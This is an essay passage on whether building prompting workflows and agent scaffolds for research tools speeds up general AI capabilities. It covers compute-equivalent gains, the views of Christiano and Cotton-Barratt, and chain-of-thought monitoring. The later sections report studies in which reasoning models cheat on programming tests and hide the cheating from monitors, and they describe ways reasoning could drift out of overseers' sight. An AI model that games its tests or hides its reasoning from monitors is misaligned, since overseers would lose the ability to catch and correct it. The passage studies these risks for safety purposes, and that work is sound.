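Somebody who is about to build a research tool can't wait for a study of how much the prompting papers changed. They may want the tool to help with medical reviews or alignment research and nothing else, yet a developer could later train its method into a model that helps with everything. The argument that this makes their work general capability research has four premises:

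1. A workflow that gets good results shows that some behaviour is worth having.
2. Developers can cheaply turn that behaviour into a training target.
3. A model trained this way gets better at far more than the original task.
4. Publishing the workflow makes all this happen sooner.

The argument needs all four, so a tool escapes it if even one is false.

### Testing the premises on known cases

Developers learn most from a workflow when someone has tested its parts separately. Wei and colleagues replaced the reasoning steps with dots or bare equations and showed that the content of the steps mattered. Even a failed workflow can be useful. Huang and colleagues found that prompting models to correct themselves turned some right answers into wrong ones, and SCoRe's training then targeted that fault. Popularity is a poorer guide to a workflow's value, since AutoGPT became famous while it was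 still bad at finishing tasks. Ought found that it helps to ask about a placebo in every paragraph, which is useful to people who read trials but would not have helped OpenAI much in training o1.

Training a behaviour into a model has often taken little data or computing power. Yao and colleagues used 3,000 ReAct traces, and Harness-Zero needed a few hundred corrected runs for each kind of work. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques of this kind and estimated that fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the original model, and for some less than 0.01%.

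These estimates leave out human labour. In one maths project they cover, people judged 800,000 reasoning steps so that a model could learn to do the same. The fine-tuning used about 0.001% of the original compute, but at five seconds a step the judging would take more than 1,100 hours. So training takes few resources if software can check the results or somebody else has already supplied the labels, but neither is true of Ought's thirty-year forecasts.

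The cases differ most in whether the trained behaviour helps with other tasks. PaLM, fine-tuned on its own majority votes, improved on six benchmarks it had not trained on. Toolformer, which Meta trained to call tools, beat a GPT-3 model with about 20 times its training compute on questions about facts, maths and dates, but it did not translate noticeably better, despite having a translation tool. Teaching a model the filing rules of one county court will not make it better at chemistry. Step-by-step reasoning is famous partly because it helped with so many kinds of task, so it is a misleading guide to what usually happens.

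A training method can be applied in new domains even when the skill it taught does not transfer to them. Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on arithmetic and common-sense questions, but the same loop could be applied to any task with checkable answers. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone who has trained a model to check maths solutions could train another to check instructions for biology experiments.

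The premise about timing is the weakest. For step-by-step reasoning, the evidence in the previous section suggests that publication sped up progress by months at most, and several people built tool loops independently. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a researcher recalls giving up ambitious capability projects out of concern about their effects, then seeing someone else do each of them soon afterwards. This is one person's memory, and it still implies a short delay. The same researcher worries that people who want to continue their work have a motive to believe it makes no difference.

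The premises about breadth and timing are also hard to satisfy together. If a procedure would help with almost everything, many well-funded people are probably already looking for it, so one more publication changes little. Publication could bring a narrow skill forward by years, since nobody else may be working on it, but the effect would be limited to that skill.

| Work | Shows a useful behaviour? | Cheap to train in? | Helps with other tasks? | Does publishing speed it up? |
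|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Yes | Yes, if answers are checkable | Very widely | Perhaps by months |
| A loop of thoughts and tool calls | Yes | Yes | Widely | Probably not by much |
| Elicit's way of reading a trial | Yes | Only with correct answers to compare | Partly, such as searching every paragraph | Unknown |
| A connection to a company's stock records | Only that the records are useful | No, because they keep changing | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
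| A limit on what an agent may spend | That a limit is useful | The habit of asking first, but not the limit | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |

The argument is therefore strong for general reasoning procedures, such as planning, checking and dividing up a problem, though publishing them may have sped up progress only slightly. The argument is weak for work whose value lies in one field's data, sources or permissions, because a developer who copied all of it would gain little in other fields.

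### Gains that arrive before any training

Some workflows improve general capabilities on the day they come out, before anybody trains a model on them. Davidson and colleagues measure this with the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model of the same family would need compute $C'$ to reach that score without it. The gain is

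$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Step-by-step prompting raised the GSM8K score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about $540/62 \approx 9$ times the compute to train. On this benchmark, the prompt therefore helped roughly as much as a ninefold increase in training compute.

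Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. One was LATS, a scaffold that combines tree search with tools and written reflections. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary worked examples, even though GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train. However, LATS used about 80 times as much compute on each problem.

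These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to test a new technique on benchmarks that suit it. The largest PaLM model had also trained on too little text for its size, which made scaling up look less effective than it was. Their estimates for step-by-step prompting were much lower with newer models. The measure has no meaning for some scaffolds, because no amount of extra training lets a model run code without a scaffold.

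Still, interface work on general reasoning can make a model more capable immediately, whatever developers do later. Other interface work may be dangerous even if it leaves a model's general abilities unchanged. Davidson and colleagues describe a GPT-4 agent, connected to laboratory equipment, that searched the web, planned chemical syntheses and carried out several of them. They recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best scaffolds available, and leaving a safety margin for scaffolds not yet invented. Rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover improvements from scaffolding, since people can make them with very little compute.

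### The case for avoiding side effects

The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside want their colleagues to minimise "capabilities externalities", the ways in which safety work speeds up AI in general. Their list of general capabilities includes reasoning, planning, research, efficiency and internet access, but not specialised applications such as climate modelling. By that standard, ReAct was clearly capability work, while a tool that helps climate scientists find the right dataset would not be.

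They ask researchers to measure the side effects instead of trusting their intuition. One example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice unfamiliar inputs. Image classifiers get better at it as they get better at recognising ordinary images, so a researcher can appear to make progress on safety by building a better classifier. But if the trend continued, even a perfect classifier would score only about 88% on their measure of anomaly detection. To exceed that score, safety researchers have to improve anomaly detection by more than the gain in classification would predict.

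Hendrycks and Woodside divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as the evidence allows) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents as true). They count accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety goals. Helping a research assistant find more correct answers adds to capabilities, but getting it to report when a paper doesn't contain the answer may not.

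Testing a workflow on today's models would detect some capability gains. It would have detected the gain from "Let's think step by step" in 2022, but it can't show the effect of training a later model on the workflow. To estimate that, somebody could fine-tune a small open model on a few hundred of the tool's traces and test it on unrelated tasks, such as programming. A large rise in its score would be a warning. No rise would be weaker evidence in the other direction, because larger models sometimes generalize more from the same traces.

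The usual objection is that strictly avoiding work that improves capabilities would rule out too much. Training a model on human feedback makes it both less harmful and more useful, as does much work on reliability. A safety researcher who gave up all such work might delay capability progress only slightly. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that safety research may one day need to accept some capability gains, but argue that it can still make progress in many areas without them.

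### Christiano's case for better agents

Christiano disagreed more fundamentally about agents. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* describes faster progress in language-model agents as neutral for safety, or perhaps positive. He meant agents like AutoGPT, in which software joins separate steps that people can understand.

One reason is that such an agent chooses each step by predicting what a person would approve of. It doesn't need a measurable goal, so it has no score to game. A good scaffold also lets a weaker model do a given job. Christiano worried most about models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and he thought this was less likely in weaker models that had been optimised less in training. Splitting a task into understandable parts gives people more places to intervene, which was the hope behind iterated amplification.

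The other reason is that finding improvements to scaffolds early would leave fewer of them for later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and Christiano feared they would spend only millions on agents. Somebody could then make AI much more capable suddenly by investing a little more in scaffolds. The previous section's guess that each day gained now gives back about half a day later comes from this argument.

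Half a day can be a fair price because Christiano thinks time will be worth more once AI is powerful. Researchers will have more realistic systems to study, and governments will take the risks more seriously. If a day later is worth $v$ times a day now, and the share given back is $g$, the net benefit of speeding up by one day is

$$gv - 1.$$

Christiano guesses that $g$ is 0.5 and that $v$ is about 2 for technical safety work, so the trade breaks even. He expects $v$ to be higher for government policy. If $v$ were 4, the world would gain the equivalent of one present day, but if $g$ were only 0.1 with the same $v$, it would lose the equivalent of 0.6 present days.

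Despite this, Christiano strongly discouraged people from deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety. Capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher would add little. Better agents would also attract more money to AI as a whole.

Training prompting and scaffolding techniques into models weakens several of these reasons. Christiano expected knowledge about agents to be of marginal use at best for systems trained as a whole on their results, but it was quite useful in the cases described earlier. Wu and colleagues made the ReAct format part of a reward, and Cursor trained Composer inside the harness its customers use. Training a model on the results of whole runs also brings back the risk that it learns to game its score.

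The guess about timing is also dated. Christiano notes that progress in neglected areas gives back the most time later, while progress in heavily funded areas can cause even more progress later. OpenAI, Moonshot and Cursor have all trained agents since the guess was made, so half a day is probably too high for agents today. The argument may still apply to kinds of scaffold that few people are working on.

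### Agents whose plans people can read

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made a related case in 2023, based on where an agent's ability to pursue goals comes from. A model can imitate a goal-directed person in its training text. Developers can also select for goal-directed behaviour by fine-tuning a model on the results it achieves, or they can leave the model unchanged and put the goal into a scaffold, which prompts the model for a plan and then for each step.

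Cotton-Barratt preferred the scaffold because people can read the agent's plans and edit its goals, whereas fine-tuning for results may produce goals that nobody wrote down. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggested using fine-tuning to make individual answers helpful and truthful, and avoiding heavy training on success at long real-world tasks. Combining the scaffold with such training would be worrying, because an agent that had picked up goals in training might have a reason to write misleading plans.

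Cotton-Barratt also thought it would be good to improve scaffolds early, because safety researchers would have longer to learn how to oversee them. One critic replied that scaffolds might provide a series of improvements instead of a single one, so finding some early would still leave others to find later.

Scaffolding alone doesn't make a model behave better. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six leading models, in their February 2026 versions, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds, a ReAct loop and a multi-agent scaffold, each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, averaged over models and tests. Gringras had decided in advance to treat a change that small as no real difference.

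A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question among several workers and combines their replies, lowered the score by 7.3 points. When the scaffold divided up a multiple-choice question, it usually left the answer options out of what the workers saw, which seems to be the main cause of the drop. Changing the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests, partly because the two formats need different marking.

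The averages also hide large differences. On sycophancy, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, so a builder has to test the particular combination of model and scaffold. Gringras mostly used Opus 4.6 to build the test software, which might have favoured that model, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work. None of the tests measured how easily a person could follow what an agent was doing, which was Cotton-Barratt's reason for preferring scaffolds.

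### What happened to readability

Developers then largely did what Cotton-Barratt had advised against, by training agents on the results of whole runs. Many of the steps that had been passed between separate model calls became part of a single model's chain of thought. People can often still read that text, but it no longer gives them the same information.

When a scaffold makes two separate calls, the second call receives only the text the software passes on. Anything the model computed in the first call but did not write down is lost. Within a single run, the model can use both the written reasoning and its internal calculations for earlier tokens when it generates later ones.

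*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning is still important. Information inside a language model moves upward through its layers and can return to the lower layers only as a written token, so a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text. A model therefore has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and it often does so from habit on easier ones. Monitoring that relies on the habit is less secure, since a model could lose or override it.

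Training reasoning into models may even have made it more candid in one respect. A chatbot prompted to reason has been trained to make all its text, including the reasoning, look helpful and harmless. R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on the content of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues report that reasoning models planning to cheat on a test often write something like "Let's hack". An automatic monitor can look for such statements and stop the model before it acts.

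They list four ways to lose this advantage:

- With enough reinforcement learning, the text may drift away from ordinary language, since only the final result earns a reward. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese was a mild case.
- Developers may train the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter or more polite. DeepSeek did this to improve readability when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, but the same kind of pressure can teach a model to hide things.
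- Training that rewards a pleasant final answer can affect the reasoning as well, because the same weights write both.
- New kinds of model may do long reasoning internally, without writing it as text.

Later research suggests that reading a model's chain of thought is less reliable than it looks. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested which steps affected the answer. They cut small Qwen models off after each step, had them continue 50 times, and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice, in very similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first time, this changed nothing, but the second time the model found a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its eventual answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models that read the solutions were only partly able to identify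 the steps that mattered. Special training helped them considerably on solutions with wrong answers, but much less on those with right ones.

Shorter reasoning is cheaper, and training for it has a cost in readability. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained an open OpenAI model to reason more briefly about science questions. An AI judge scored how complete and understandable its reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then rewarded reasoning that made the model's own output easier to predict. If $z_i$ is one of $n$ chains of thought for question $x$, and $o_i$ is the output that followed it, the reward is

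$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an output, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after reasoning from the other attempts, so vague reasoning that would fit any answer gets no reward. Using this reward recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

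They also tried it on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this from a monitor. The new training raised the share of cheating the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with few false alarms. Developers can therefore repair some of the damage, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

The outlook for monitoring the strongest models' reasoning has worsened. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning on request, which would make it hard for them to hide things there. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expected monitoring to get harder, partly because models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning. It also found that reinforcement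 learning and training on text from other models can each give a model more control over its reasoning. The effect of training on other models' text matters here because it is one of the main ways developers build a scaffold into a model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, based on tests of unreleased models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also do more reasoning without writing it down, and wants every leading developer to publish how the two are related in its own models.

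Cotton-Barratt's preference therefore still makes sense, but it now has to apply to the boundaries that remain in software. People can read a message to a sub-agent even if they can't trust the reasoning that produced it. Cotton-Barratt foresaw that training might make these messages less readable too. The published example of a summary Composer wrote for itself is in plain English, but rewarding the model for finished tasks doesn't ensure that later summaries will be.

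### Choices for someone building a research tool

Most tools mix general and specialised parts, so it helps to consider the parts separately. Suppose a small team is building an assistant for questions about drug trials. The team connects a model to a trial registry and to its own private records, gives the model a checklist for reading trials, and runs it in a general loop of planning, searching, drafting and criticising. The argument has little force against the connections or most of the checklist, but it has more against the loop, which a developer could use everywhere.

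The team could therefore work on the connection and the checklist and borrow an existing loop. Borrowing a loop might reduce quality this year, since a better loop can help a lot. The loss may not last, because developers most readily train general habits, such as checking a draft, into models. The next model still won't contain the private records, so it will still need the connection. The team should also consider whether the specialised part is dangerous, since helping a model run a chemistry laboratory carries much more risk than helping it read trials.

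It could also keep the steps separate and let users inspect each one. This makes mistakes easier to find, but the tool will often be slower than an agent trained as a whole, and it may score lower. Inspection keeps people in control, but it also has a less obvious drawback. If users mark each step as right or wrong, the team will collect excellent training data, the kind of labels that took the maths project over a thousand hours.

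Christiano guessed that sharing information about what AI systems can and can't do does 5 to 10 times more good than harm, mainly because people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. The team could report how often its assistant is wrong, and on which questions, without releasing its prompts or traces. In 2023, ARC Evals, the group that became METR, similarly described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually share much more.

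Holding back details makes results harder to check. Gringras released the test code so that others could look for bias in it, and without seeing the harness, readers can't tell whether a score is due to the model or the harness. The team might publish the specialised parts in full and describe the general loop only briefly. It should be most careful about releasing large sets of questions with correct answers, because developers can use them to score a model's answers automatically, which removes one of the main obstacles to training. Keeping some of the answers private preserves a fair test, but outsiders then have to trust the team's marking.

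The team also has to decide who may train on its traces. If it uses a commercial model, it can look for a contract that forbids the provider from training on the team's data. That may cost more, and the team can't easily confirm that the provider complies. Running an open model on its own computers gives the team more control, but it has to maintain them, and the model may be weaker. The team could make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning from users, as OpenAI did with o1, but a research tool is much less useful if its users can't see how it reached an answer.

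Sharing traces can be worthwhile if the team wants models to improve at its own subject. The team could share only the runs that depend on specialised knowledge, and ask the developer not to reward or penalise the wording of the reasoning. Even then, the traces will contain some general habits of planning and checking, and the team has no practical way to remove these from the weights once a developer has trained on them.
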